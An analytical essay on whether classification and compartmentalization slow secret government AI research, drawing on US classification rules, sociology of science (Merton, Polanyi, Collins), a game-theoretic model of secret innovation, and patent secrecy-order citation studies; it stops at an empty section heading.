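# Whether classification and compartmentalization slow secret AI research

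## Classification, compartmentalization and the meaning of slower research

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Compartmentalization divides a project so that each person knows only what their own work requires. Weapons designers, codebreakers and intelligence officers have worked under both for generations, and some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) for governments now do too. It is not obvious whether these rules slow the research, or by how much.

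In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump told US military and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allowed them to develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. He also asked for a plan for AI computing centers with high security requirements. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how American courts would treat a more sweeping proposal to classify AI research wherever it takes place, including in private companies. They see a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies sensitive nuclear research, and expect the main obstacle to be the First Amendment, since courts presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional.

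### How classified research works

The main American classification rules are set out in a public document, *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed and the Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, oversees. Under the order, an authorized official may classify information as Confidential if a leak could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control, so a private company's own research falls outside the system. Scientific and technological matters that relate to national security may be classified, but basic research with no clear link to national security is exempt.

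Two less familiar rules in the order matter for AI. Anyone who summarizes or draws on classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that itself meets the standard for classification. A training dataset assembled from public documents could in principle become classified this way.

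To see a piece of classified information, a person needs a security clearance (the government's decision, after a background investigation, that the person may see classified information), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. Many of these people work for contractors, national laboratories, or federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) rather than directly for the government. The government owns the national laboratories, but a contractor usually runs them, and they may do open and classified work side by side. FFRDCs are non-profit or university-run bodies that serve the US government under long-term contracts.

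Clearances take time, and published figures differ partly because they cover different stages of the process. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in 2026 that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took 243 days on average and a Secret clearance 197. More than half of that time went to adjudication, when an official weighs the finished investigation. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 60 and 40 days, but those figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The council also estimates that about 80 percent of workers under vetting can start on a preliminary decision. This is weak evidence that staff on a classified AI project could start early, because only about half of the agencies supplied data and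 the estimate includes people whose jobs involve no secrets. Hiring someone who already holds a clearance is much quicker. The council says a transfer within the Department of War takes up to two days, although ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved security alert can stop a move to a new contract or program.

Need-to-know is a judgment about whether a particular person needs a particular piece of information, and often a colleague has to make it. A security briefing for cleared employees, reposted by the government document archive The Black Vault, requires whoever holds the information to check the other person's identity, clearance and need. An engineer who wants to mention a failed experiment over lunch has to check all three first.

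Formal compartments go beyond such case-by-case judgments. Sensitive compartmented information, which derives from intelligence sources and methods, has its own control systems, and people may use or discuss it only inside an approved secure facility (SCIF). A special access program imposes stricter rules than normal for information at the same classification level. Under the 2009 order, officials may create one only if the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary access rules would not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

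Similar rules apply to computers. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information into any AI system that is internet-enabled, or that connects to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to environments without the right accreditation. The notice does not explicitly require an air gap (no connection to the internet or to less protected networks), but it does rule out pasting a secret document into an ordinary commercial chatbot. Secure networks are often separate from one another as well, so the White House memorandum requires setting up exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several "enclaves" (separately protected networks).

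The last restriction applies to what people write. A nondisclosure agreement can require a researcher to submit a manuscript for prepublication review, in which officials look for classified material. A cleared employee who thinks a classification is improper can normally challenge it, and the 2009 order protects the challenger from retribution, but this procedure does not cover documents under prepublication review.

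### External and internal secrecy

Some of these rules keep information from people outside the organization, and others keep it from colleagues or superiors within. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024), a study of research in national security agencies, calls the first kind external secrecy and the second internal secrecy. Joseph and Poznansky argue that agencies need internal secrecy to sustain external secrecy, because a spy who gets inside learns less and an employee who leaks documents has fewer to leak.

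External and internal secrecy usually come together, but they don't have to. An institute of sixty people building a system to transcribe speech in rare languages could have either one alone. In one version, everyone holds a clearance and works in one guarded building. No results leave it, but all sixty share the same code, read every result and argue at the same weekly meeting, so the secrecy is only external. In another version, there are no guards or clearances, and any visiting academic can read the code and keep a copy. But the director wants two independent attempts at the problem, so she splits the staff into two groups and forbids each to see the other's work until both have finished. This secrecy is only internal, since visitors can see work that some of the staff cannot. If the institute fell behind, the director might look for ways to bring in outside ideas in the first version,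 while in the second she would only have to let her own staff talk.

Internal secrecy can also change over a project's life. Joseph and Poznansky think it matters most early on, when a few people test prototypes without a manager or compliance officer knowing. Later, even a secretive agency may share the project widely across the national security community to improve it.

### The research cycle

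Most current AI comes from deep learning. Engineers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function, by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on examples. The learned numbers are called model weights. Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run the model. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models of their time.

The work is iterative. Someone proposes a change, such as a different mix of training data or a way for the network to handle long documents with less computation. The team tries it in a small experiment, typically by training one small model with the change and one without, then comparing their errors on data not used in training. Many ideas fail at this stage. The team tests the successful ones in larger runs, because a gain at small scale can shrink or vanish at large scale. Such a run may occupy a great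 many processors for weeks. The team then evaluates the result on test problems and studies what the model still gets wrong, which suggests the next idea. Over many rounds, the team accumulates algorithmic insight, meaning techniques and design know-how that make a system better or cheaper to train or run.

Joseph and Poznansky describe innovation as a novel idea, then a pilot test, then a decision to develop and deploy. A deep learning team repeats the first two steps many times before it deploys anything, so a restriction that adds a small delay each time may add a large one overall. The table shows where in this cycle each restriction applies.

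| Stage | What the team needs | Restrictions that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Papers, public code, talk with colleagues | The air gap separates classified work from public code; need-to-know limits which results a researcher may hear about |
| Small experiment | Software, data, some compute | Staff must bring outside software and data across the air gap; only accredited computers may hold classified data |
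| Larger run | A great deal of compute, and engineers to keep it going | The machines must stand in a secure facility; the engineers need clearances |
| Evaluation | Test data and critical testers | Outside testers need clearances; compartments may separate the people who hold the test data from those who built the model |
| Next idea | Knowledge of what worked, here and elsewhere | Compartments limit which other teams learn the result; prepublication review limits what outsiders learn |

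A government can classify only part of the AI development process. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes a case in which only part of the evaluation is secret. Companies keep training their models commercially, while agencies are to create a classified benchmarking process that determines which models qualify for a voluntary government review of their cybersecurity risks. An agency can also keep the later training secret by taking an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and adapting it on a closed network. Government secrecy could then slow only that later training, since the most expensive training was already done without it.

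### Slower than what?

Slower research, in the sense that matters here, takes more calendar time to reach the same capability with the same people, money and compute. That still leaves open what the comparison is with, and people who argue about secrecy often slide between three questions:

- Is the secret program slower than the same team would be in the open?
- Is it slower than its open rivals?
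- Does its secrecy slow everyone else?

Testing whether secrecy harms a program would require comparing the same team with and without the secrecy rules. Nobody can run a program twice, so the evidence has to come from closely matched programs with different secrecy rules, from programs whose rules changed partway through, or from people who have worked under both systems and can estimate the difference.

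A secret program's position relative to open rivals is easier to observe but harder to interpret. The program may lose months to its own security and still lead because it has more compute, or it may trail because it pays badly. In a White House memorandum of June 2026, for example, Trump ordered agencies to close "the capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. So the government regarded its own staff as behind, but in the models they can use, not in research, and the remedy in that passage is faster procurement from several suppliers. The memorandum's order does not show how much classification delayed research, if at all.

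Secrecy can also slow research by outsiders, which a government may want. Economists often look for this effect in follow-on invention (later invention that builds on an earlier one), which they commonly measure by patent citations. Around 1940, before any official order, the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues began to hold back papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists got their own measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The historian claims only that the German effort might have gone quite differently had they seen the paper. Even if that is right, the episode shows that outsiders lost time,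 but not how much the secrecy slowed the physicists who withheld their papers.

The effect of a security delay also depends on whether it recurs. Suppose, for illustration, that a team completes a research cycle every 14 days and security procedures add two days to each cycle. Over two years the team completes about 46 cycles instead of 52, and the shortfall keeps growing. An eight-month wait for clearances causes a larger delay at first, but it ends, at least until the team needs someone new. Some procedures cause no delay because the paperwork is processed during a three-week training run. A program with enough money may also make up lost time by buying more compute, in which case secrecy increases spending without delaying the schedule.

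### Where the time could go

If secrecy does slow the program that practices it, the loss has to come through some channel. The plausible ones are these:

- Outside literature and code. Cleared researchers can still read public papers, but they may find it harder to bring public software, data and models into their own work, or to ask the authors about them.
- Peer criticism. Fewer people are in a position to spot a mistake or to tell a team that its approach is a dead end.
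- Exchange between teams. Groups in separate compartments may repeat each other's failures. They may also miss tacit knowledge, the skill that people pass on by working together and that papers and manuals do not capture.
- Recruitment. Some candidates cannot get a clearance, some will not wait for one, and some want to publish.
- Tools and computing. A secure site may have less compute than an open one, or older software.

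Internal secrecy causes the loss of exchange between teams. The other causes of delay stem mainly from external secrecy, although compartments can also reduce peer criticism. How much delay each one causes is an empirical question, and for a given project it could be close to none. Secrecy may also save time. Joseph and Poznansky argue that it lets researchers test risky ideas that a manager in an open agency would refuse to approve.

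## Arguments that secrecy slows research, and the replies

The best-known arguments that secrecy slows research predate deep learning, and their proponents were mostly thinking of universities. They reasoned from how scientists cooperate, and none of them compared the speed of a secret program with that of an open one. Some of their arguments apply to the secret program itself, and others only to the people it excludes.

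### Credit for published findings

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists hold one another to. One of them, which he called "communism", is that a finding belongs to the whole scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Colleagues can recognize only work they have seen, so a scientist who wants credit has to publish, and everyone else can then build on the result. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm.

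Merton's example of a scientist who broke the norm of sharing results is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist and chemist who kept important discoveries to himself. Merton writes that people admired his talent but disapproved of his silence. The complaint is that Cavendish deprived others of his discoveries. Merton does not suggest that Cavendish would have discovered more, or sooner, if he had published. A government planning a secret program can accept this argument and still conclude that the loss falls on outsiders.

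Another of Merton's norms, universalism, applies more directly to the secret program. It holds that scientific careers should be open to anyone with the talent, and Merton thinks that excluding people for any reason other than incompetence holds back knowledge. He had racial and class barriers in mind, but clearance rules also turn away some able people, for instance over foreign ties or debts. How much this slows research depends on whether the program can find equally good people who pass, which can't be determined from Merton's argument.

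The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed the argument about incentives in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). An employer cannot easily observe how hard a scientist is thinking, so it makes sense to reward results. The rule of priority rewards whoever announces a result first, which gives scientists a reason to work fast and to disclose what they find. Disclosure then lets other experts check the claim. A classified program removes the reward for disclosure, though its scientists may still race for a promotion or the approval of a few cleared colleagues.

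Whether researchers work more slowly when they can't earn citations depends on how well other rewards replace them. A researcher who believes their country urgently needs the system may not miss the citations. Those who would miss them can turn down the job, which makes recruiting harder for the program.

Unclassified research is also less open than Merton's norm of sharing suggests. *Counter Norms*, Mallick's lecture on the sociology of science, pairs Merton's norms with opposites that scientists also follow. The opposite of sharing is secrecy, and scientists keep their newest findings secret until they can publish or patent them. Competition for credit drives both the secrecy and the eventual publication. So anyone who compares a classified laboratory with a perfectly open one will overstate how much classification slows research.

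### Adjusting to other people's results

In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) made an argument more directly about speed. He contrasts scientists with a group of women shelling peas, who would shell just as many if they were separated, because nobody's work depends on anyone else's. If every scientist worked in complete isolation, each would carry on for a while with problems that came out of what everyone already knew. Progress would stop when those problems ran out, because no new results would arrive to suggest others.

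According to Polanyi, scientists normally adjust their efforts to the results that others have published. He illustrates this with a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them and having each work alone fails, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving each helper a complete duplicate set is hardly better than relying on the best single person. The fast method is to have everyone work on one puzzle in sight of the others, so that whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest look for the next step it makes possible.

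Strict compartmentalization is a lot like dividing up the pieces of Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle among the helpers. Two compartments that unknowingly work on the same problem are like helpers with duplicate sets. Polanyi does not discuss external secrecy alone, which differs because it would be like putting one helper behind a one-way mirror, where she can see the whole table but nobody can see the pieces she has fitted.

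Polanyi also claims that central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill, though he was mainly arguing against a campaign in Britain to plan research for public benefit. *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (Hartl, 2012) considers several objections and holds that his main conclusions need a more moderate form. They certainly do if they are applied to secrecy. Polanyi predicts a standstill when scientists each work alone, but several hundred people who talk freely within a secret project can still build on each other's work, though they have fewer colleagues to draw on than scientists who publish openly.

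### Reading without publishing

Defenders of a secret program have a good reply to Polanyi. Its staff can study every published paper, use public code and adapt open-weight models while publishing nothing themselves. On this view, they should be faster than any single open rival because they have their own results as well as everything the open field has published.

Secret programs that read open research would still lose whatever outsiders might have made of their results. Suppose a field produces 100 useful results a year, and outsiders get one further useful result from every two they read. A secret program that produces 10 of the 100 forgoes about 5 follow-on results, which is a modest loss when it can read the other 90. A program that produces 60 forgoes up to 30 and has only 40 to read. One-way reading therefore works better for a program that follows the field than for one that leads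 it, and it stops working if open rivals stop publishing. It also does nothing about internal secrecy, since a researcher who can read published papers from anywhere may still be barred from reading a memo written in the same building.

The reply also holds only if reading is enough. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, then a new type of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Several reputable laboratories tried to copy it, but Collins reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone with a working laser had learned something crucial about building it through personal contact, and nobody succeeded if their informant was a middleman who had not built one.

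Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* why people who followed the very good information in the journals built something that looked like a laser but would not lase. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) connected to its top electrode. Anyone working from the circuit diagram, which would not normally show how long the wire should be, naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and this made the connecting lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser could not work with it. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser knew to build an awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.

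This is a serious problem for a secret program that relies on the open literature. Its researchers can attend a conference and ask questions, but a useful question tends to reveal what the asker is working on, and a visit usually involves some exchange of information. A program might send one trusted person to talk to outside laboratories and brief the others afterward, but that person would be in the position of Collins's middleman unless they also built the system themselves. Hiring people who have already done the work outside would be better, if they can get clearances.

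The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Collins (2001) came closer to an answer by studying measurements on sapphire that other scientists were slow to repeat. He attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge, which leaves open how much. Pinch (2013) questions some of the examples in Collins's work on tacit knowledge and the conclusions Collins draws from them. The laser study covers one device and a few laboratories. It shows that papers can be insufficient, but it does not measure how much time a laboratory loses without personal contact.

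Software should also be easier to transfer between labs than lasers. A researcher who downloads public code gets much more of the working device than Collins's scientists got from a diagram, and downloading an open-weight model is more like receiving the finished laser. The researcher would still lack the development history that a visitor might ask about in casual conversation, such as which settings the developers tried and dropped, and what they did when a large training run started to go wrong.

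### Catching mistakes

Secrecy may do the most harm to error correction. A cleared researcher can read outsiders' work and object to it, but this does little to correct errors in her own work, which outsiders cannot read.

Merton thought that science had very little fraud because experts can test each other's claims, not because scientists have good character. Polanyi describes how that scrutiny covers all of science even though no one understands more than a tiny part of it. Each scientist can judge some of the work next to their own, and these overlaps connect every field to every other. A small classified program may have only one expert on a subject. The scientist in a neighboring field who would have spotted her mistake may work at a university, or in the same building but without a need to know about her work.

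Secret deep learning research has fewer critics, so a mistake can waste more time before anyone finds it. In a hypothetical case, a team believes a new training method makes its models better at mathematics, when in fact some of the test questions have slipped into the training data. If the team publishes, another group may try the method with clean data, find no gain and say so. If the work is secret, the team may spend months building on the method and discover the mistake only when a larger model disappoints its users.

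The program can replace some of this criticism from within. It already catches many bad ideas with small experiments. A director can also pay a second cleared team to repeat important results. Keeping the two teams separate would even help, since they could not copy each other's mistakes. But a second team takes money and scarce staff, and two teams trained in the same program may overlook the same errors.

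Open science also leaves some results unchecked. Polanyi describes experiments that the physicist Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, in which hydrogen atoms appeared to give a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. If true, the result would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but they did not believe the result and did not bother to repeat it. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing, though he admits that judging work by its plausibility sometimes suppresses original research.

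Another argument is that secrecy lets managers hide failure. In an open field, funders can compare a project's results with the better ones its rivals publish, but few people can make that comparison in a secret agency. Joseph and Poznansky quote a senior official of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as saying in 2001 that the office had no access to certain CIA accounts and had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s. A failed project funded from such an account could continue for a long time. Hiding failure may be harder in classified AI than in other secret technology, at least while good commercial models exist, because an analyst who uses one at home will notice if the model at work is worse.

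### A theory in which secrecy helps

Joseph and Poznansky argue that secrecy can help innovation. They accept that organizations in which people share ideas internally tend to be innovative, but note that secretive national security agencies have still produced some radical inventions. They attribute this to managers in open agencies refusing some worthwhile tests for fear of blame, while a researcher in a secret agency can run a test first and ask permission afterward.

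The model is a game between a researcher and a manager. The researcher has an idea and can drop it, ask permission for a pilot test, or run the pilot without telling the manager. The last option exists only in a secret institution. If there is a pilot, the manager sees the result and decides whether to deploy the invention. The damage in the model is political, such as blame for wasted money, a fatal accident or unethical experiments. Whoever authorizes a step takes the full damage, and the other person takes a smaller share for working in the same place.

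The table gives the meaning of Joseph and Poznansky's variables, with numbers for a worked example that does not come from them.

| Variable | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| π | The invention's true effect on the agency's goals, which neither person knows in advance | unknown |
| e₀ | The effect both expect before any research | 1 |
| m | The pilot's result, an imperfect signal of π | unknown |
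| θ | How much the pilot improves the invention | 2 |
| λ | The chance, judged in advance, that the pilot goes well enough for the manager to deploy | 0.30 |
| e₁ | The effect they expect if the pilot goes that well | 10 |
| k_D, k_R | The political cost of authorizing the pilot, for the manager (D) and the researcher (R) | 4 and 2 |
| c_D, c_R | The political cost of authorizing deployment, for each | 2 and 2 |
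| x | The share of a cost that falls on the person who did not authorize the step | 0.5 |

Take the open agency first. If the manager approves the pilot, he pays 4 whatever happens. With probability λ the pilot goes well, and he deploys an invention worth e₁ + θ = 12 at a cost of 2, for a net gain of 10. So he approves only if 10λ is at least 4, which means that λ must be at least 0.40. In general, he refuses when

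λ < k_D / (e₁ + θ − c_D).

An idea with λ = 0.30 would leave him with 3 − 4 = −1 on average, and he turns it down.

In the secret agency, the researcher can pay for the pilot herself, at a cost of 2. If it goes well, she takes the result to the manager, who has every reason to deploy at that point. He authorizes the deployment, so she bears only half of her deployment cost, and her net gain is 12 − 1 = 11. The pilot is worth running in secret if

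λ > k_R / (e₁ + θ − c_R x),

which is 2/11, or about 0.18. At λ = 0.30 she can expect 3.3 − 2 = 1.3. Ideas with a λ between 0.18 and 0.40 therefore get a test only in the secret agency.

The example also needs an e₀ below 2, so that the manager would not deploy the idea without a pilot. In Joseph and Poznansky's game tree, a manager who deploys an untested idea expects e₀ − c_D, so he would go ahead whenever e₀ is above 2. They print the condition as e₀ < k_D, which in this example means below 4. A value of 1 satisfies both versions, but it makes the idea risky, because for the average to be 1, the seven pilots in ten that go badly must indicate an effect of about −2.9.

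Most of the gap between 0.18 and 0.40 comes from the assumption that the researcher minds the pilot's political cost less than the manager does. Joseph and Poznansky stress that secrecy can help even if the two have identical costs, because the researcher can still pass on much of the cost of deployment. They are right, but the effect is small in this example. If k_R is also 4, the secret threshold rises to 4/11, about 0.36, and nobody tests the idea with λ = 0.30. Passing on costs matters more when deployment is very controversial. If both deployment costs were 8 and both pilot costs were 4, with e₁ + θ still at 12, the open manager would need to be certain of success, while the researcher would go ahead with any chance above one half.

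The manager could stop this by checking what his staff are doing, but in the model he chooses not to, even if checking is free and reveals everything. At λ = 0.30, discovering the pilot would force him either to take responsibility for it, at an expected loss of 1, or to shut it down and get nothing. If he does not look, he bears half the pilot's cost and can expect 3 − 2 = 1. Joseph and Poznansky call this don't-ask-don't-tell. Their formal version assumes that both people face the same pilot cost, k, which only the researcher knows at first. With the example's other numbers, she asks permission when k is below 3, works in secret in the narrow range between 3 and 3.3, and gives up above that.

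The model also has to deal with lying, since only the researcher sees what happened in a secret pilot. In the example, she bears 1 of the deployment cost and the manager bears 2, so she would like to deploy some mediocre inventions that he would reject, and she might improve her report accordingly. The manager can avoid this by choosing a researcher who cares more about the consequences. Her reports are fully honest if c_R = c_D/x, here 4, because her half of the cost then equals his. This raises her threshold for secret work to 0.20. The manager's own condition for wanting such a researcher is

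λ > k_D x / (e₁ + θ − c_D),

which also comes to 0.20, so the idea with λ = 0.30 still goes ahead. Joseph and Poznansky call the ideal candidate an unscrupulous patriot, someone who cares little about how the research looks and a great deal about whether the product will hurt the country. Merton relied on a whole profession to keep researchers honest, and this arrangement relies on the manager's judgment of one person's character.

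According to the model, secrecy should benefit two kinds of ideas. With the first, nobody knows whether the invention will help or harm, and the pilot does minor political damage. With the second, the invention looks very promising, but the research is so controversial that no manager wants to authorize it. Joseph and Poznansky expect secret research to fail more often than open research, but to produce more radical inventions when it succeeds.

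The model addresses which ideas get tested and does not measure time. It also omits most of the harms that worried Merton and Polanyi, such as the lack of outside critics. The secrecy that helps in the model is between a researcher and her superior. It does not require teams to keep information from each other, or a ban on publishing after the pilot ends.

The theory also seems to have limited relevance to everyday AI research. Joseph and Poznansky note that research with no political downside always goes ahead in the open. A failed experiment on a few processors embarrasses nobody, so a deep learning researcher rarely needs to hide one. An enormous speculative training run might look like a scandalous waste of money, but it would be hard to hide, because her manager would probably notice that the processors were in use. The theory fits better where the research itself is controversial, for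 example because it uses data that people would object to.

### MKULTRA and CORONA

Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the theory with two programs from the early Cold War. MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, is their example of a promising but very controversial idea. Allen Dulles, the agency's director, authorized the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to set it up in 1953, with $300,000 exempt from financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, and he kept the worst details from his managers, who did not try hard to find out. Frank Olson, a civilian Army employee, fell to his death from a hotel window within weeks of unknowingly taking the drug. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter, but the investigation did not extend to the rest of MKULTRA.

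This closely matches don't-ask-don't-tell, but it is much weaker evidence that secrecy produces innovation, because MKULTRA produced no working method of mind control. After nearly a decade of experiments, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful. Joseph and Poznansky take his admission as a sign that he was the honest patriot their model requires. It could equally be an example of slow error correction in a program with almost no critics. Open institutions would presumably have refused the experiments on ethical grounds, and in this case nothing of scientific value would have been lost.

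The record is also poor. Gottlieb never explained why he kept the details from his managers, so Joseph and Poznansky infer his motives from the circumstances. He destroyed the files on the spoken order of Richard Helms, a later director. According to *The Had Some Rather Remarkable Successes* (2026), a graduate student's presentation, former CIA employees and contractors then filled the gap with their own stories, which were occasionally false and often exonerating.

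CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, was a great success. It began as an Air Force project called WS-117L. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, barred the team from building even a mockup without his specific approval and refused to fund serious development. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, the administration wanted to cut unnecessary defense spending, and a military satellite was hard to reconcile with President Eisenhower's "space for peace" policy. The team then planned to announce that WS-117L was canceled and restart it secretly under the CIA, with a scientific satellite as the cover story. Joseph and Poznansky regard this as close to a natural experiment, since the secretive CIA took up an idea that the internally more open Air Force had turned down.

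But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, before Eisenhower approved CORONA, and Sputnik changed what American officials thought about satellites. Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge this and treat the later period as a separate case. Quarles's refusal is good evidence that internal openness can block a valuable idea, but the evidence that secrecy unblocked this one is weaker, because Sputnik might have led officials to support it anyway. Joseph and Poznansky also don't describe a secret pilot test whose results won over a skeptical manager, which is the central step in their model. And WS-117L was already classified in the Air Force. The two organizations differed in who inside the government knew about the work and could stop it, so the case cannot show whether classification sped up or slowed the research.

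Joseph and Poznansky chose both cases partly because their features suited a test of the theory, and added a third, the U-2 spy plane, in a supplement. Such cases can show that managers and researchers sometimes behave as the model predicts. Finding out how often secrecy rescues a good idea would require a list of the ideas proposed in comparable open and secret agencies, including the unsuccessful ones, and secret agencies do not usually publish that.

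## Statistical studies of secrecy orders and blocked scientific exchange

Economists have estimated some of the losses that Merton and Polanyi described. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, and de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, studied American inventions that the government ordered to be kept secret. Both mainly estimate what other inventors lost, although Gross also looked at the firms that received the orders. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied scientists who lost touch with research in enemy countries after 1914. They measured the harm to scientists who stop receiving others' results. A secret program can largely avoid this harm if its staff still read the literature.

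### Secrecy orders

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to stop examining a patent application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret for as long as disclosure might harm public safety or defense. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later, but could not appeal, and from 1941 risked up to two years in prison for revealing it. Reviewers from four war agencies read the applications that patent examiners flagged, and a single vote for secrecy was enough. About one application in 25 became secret during the war. In computing and communications, a category that included radar, the share was roughly a quarter to a third between 1942 and 1944.

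The office had issued 11,182 orders by June 1945. On November 30, 1945, after the war had ended, it rescinded almost all of those still in force, and fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year. Gross based his study on this mass release. How long an invention stayed secret depended mostly on when its inventor had applied for a patent. An application from the summer of 1940 could stay secret for up to five years, and one from the spring of 1945 for a few months. Gross found records of 8,475 of the orders, and 6,353 of the applications they covered had become patents by 1979.

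He excluded Manhattan Project patents from his analysis. Officials had exempted them from the mass release, and the median one took almost 12 years to be granted, so he could not use them to compare long and short periods of secrecy. His estimates therefore cover radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, but not the atomic bomb.

The modern program is smaller. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an order lasts one year unless an agency renews it, and the recipient can appeal. De Rassenfosse and colleagues identified 2,542 patents, with application dates from 1982 to 2000, for which the patent office imposed and later lifted a secrecy order. The orders most often lasted one year, but the average was 4.1 years.

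### What other inventors lost

Both patent studies measure follow-on invention mainly by citations. Comparing secret patents directly with others would be misleading because reviewers selected the more important inventions for secrecy. In Gross's data, patents with a secrecy order eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as the typical patent from the same class and year.

He dealt with this by comparing two gaps in citation rates. Among patents whose owners did no research for the government, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to be cited. Secret patents from 1945 were about 6 points more likely, presumably because they were important and had been secret only briefly. The 13-point difference is his estimate of how much the longer secrecy reduced a patent's chance of being cited. Since about 86 percent of patents were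 cited at least once, that is a reduction of roughly 15 percent.

The 15 percent figure applies only to non-contractors. Gross found no effect for contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the main agency that commissioned wartime research, and none in the full sample. Analyzing the two groups separately seems reasonable because a contractor could ask permission to show a secret invention to military suppliers, some of whom might improve it. The difference between the groups is also statistically significant.

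The orders seem to have kept the inventions hidden. Gross collected 1,143 word roots that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and traced them through the text of other patents and Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents became relatively more common only from 1945 on. The missing citations were mostly ones that should have come from patents three or four years younger than the secret one, a gap Gross calls a missing generation of follow-on invention. Later inventors cited long-secret and briefly secret patents about equally, so the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

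Gross could not measure what happened while the orders were in force, because the Patent Office began printing citations on patents only in 1947. De Rassenfosse and colleagues wanted to measure that period. Nobody can cite a patent they cannot see, so the team counted citations to the earlier inventions that the secret patent built on.

Suppose a patent on an antenna comes out in 1984. In 1987 another firm applies for a patent on an improved version, and the Patent Office keeps the application secret until 1993. Other inventors can't cite the improvement in those years, so its citation count can't show how much follow-on work the secrecy prevented. But the original patent stays public. If the improvement had come out normally, other people would have refined it, and many of their patents would have cited the original too. So if secrecy slows this line of work, the original should gather fewer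 citations after 1987 than a similar patent whose improvement was published normally.

The actual procedure went like this:

1. For each secret patent, find public patents with the same technology class and application year, from examiners who had also handled secret ones.
2. List the earlier patents that each of these cites. This is possible for the secret patents because an examiner had already searched for related inventions.
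3. Match the earlier patents behind secret inventions with earlier patents behind public ones. They must agree in class, application year and whether the owner is American, and must have received exactly the same number of citations before the secrecy order.
4. Keep only orders that lasted more than three years. In this period the office published nothing until it granted a patent, which typically took about 23 months, so a short order hid little that would otherwise have been visible.
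5. Count citations from the year of the order until the secret patent came out, and again until five years after that.

This left 505 earlier patents that secret inventions had built on and 1,244 controls. During the secrecy period, the first group received 1.35 fewer citations per patent. The average for the whole sample was 3.31, so the main estimate is a 41 percent loss. The table shows how the figure changes with the method. The percentages for similar text are the estimated shortfall divided by the sample average.

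| Method | Loss during secrecy | Loss up to five years after release |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, main estimate | 41% | 45% |
| Citations, statistical model designed for counts | 29% | 33% |
| Citations, orders of at least six years | 43% | 48% |
| Citations, with public patents that share an earlier source with the secret one | 50% | 55% |
| Patents with similar text | 24% | 28% |
| Patents with very similar text | 53% | 52% |

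The main estimate also looks a little larger because the average it is divided by includes the patents that lost citations. The controls alone averaged 3.72 citations, and the same shortfall is 36 percent of that. "About 40 percent" fairly describes what de Rassenfosse and colleagues found, but a third is probably the safer figure.

The loss did not reverse when the secrecy ended. In the five years after the secret patent was published, the controls received about 2.5 further citations each and the other group about 1.3. If inventors had only postponed their work, the second group should have started to catch up. De Rassenfosse and colleagues call this a "lost generation", a phrase Gross also uses, but the gap was still growing at the end of their data.

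Secrecy orders that lasted less than a year should have had no effect, so they provide a useful check. The study found no statistically clear effect from them. This is weak reassurance for the secrecy period itself, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 40 percent fall. The estimate for the longer window is precise enough to rule out a fall that large.

The loss was statistically clear only among inventors more than 500 kilometers from the owner of the earlier patent. Inventors closer by may have picked up the relevant knowledge in conversation, as Collins's laser builders did, or may already have been working on the same problems.

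### What patent citations miss

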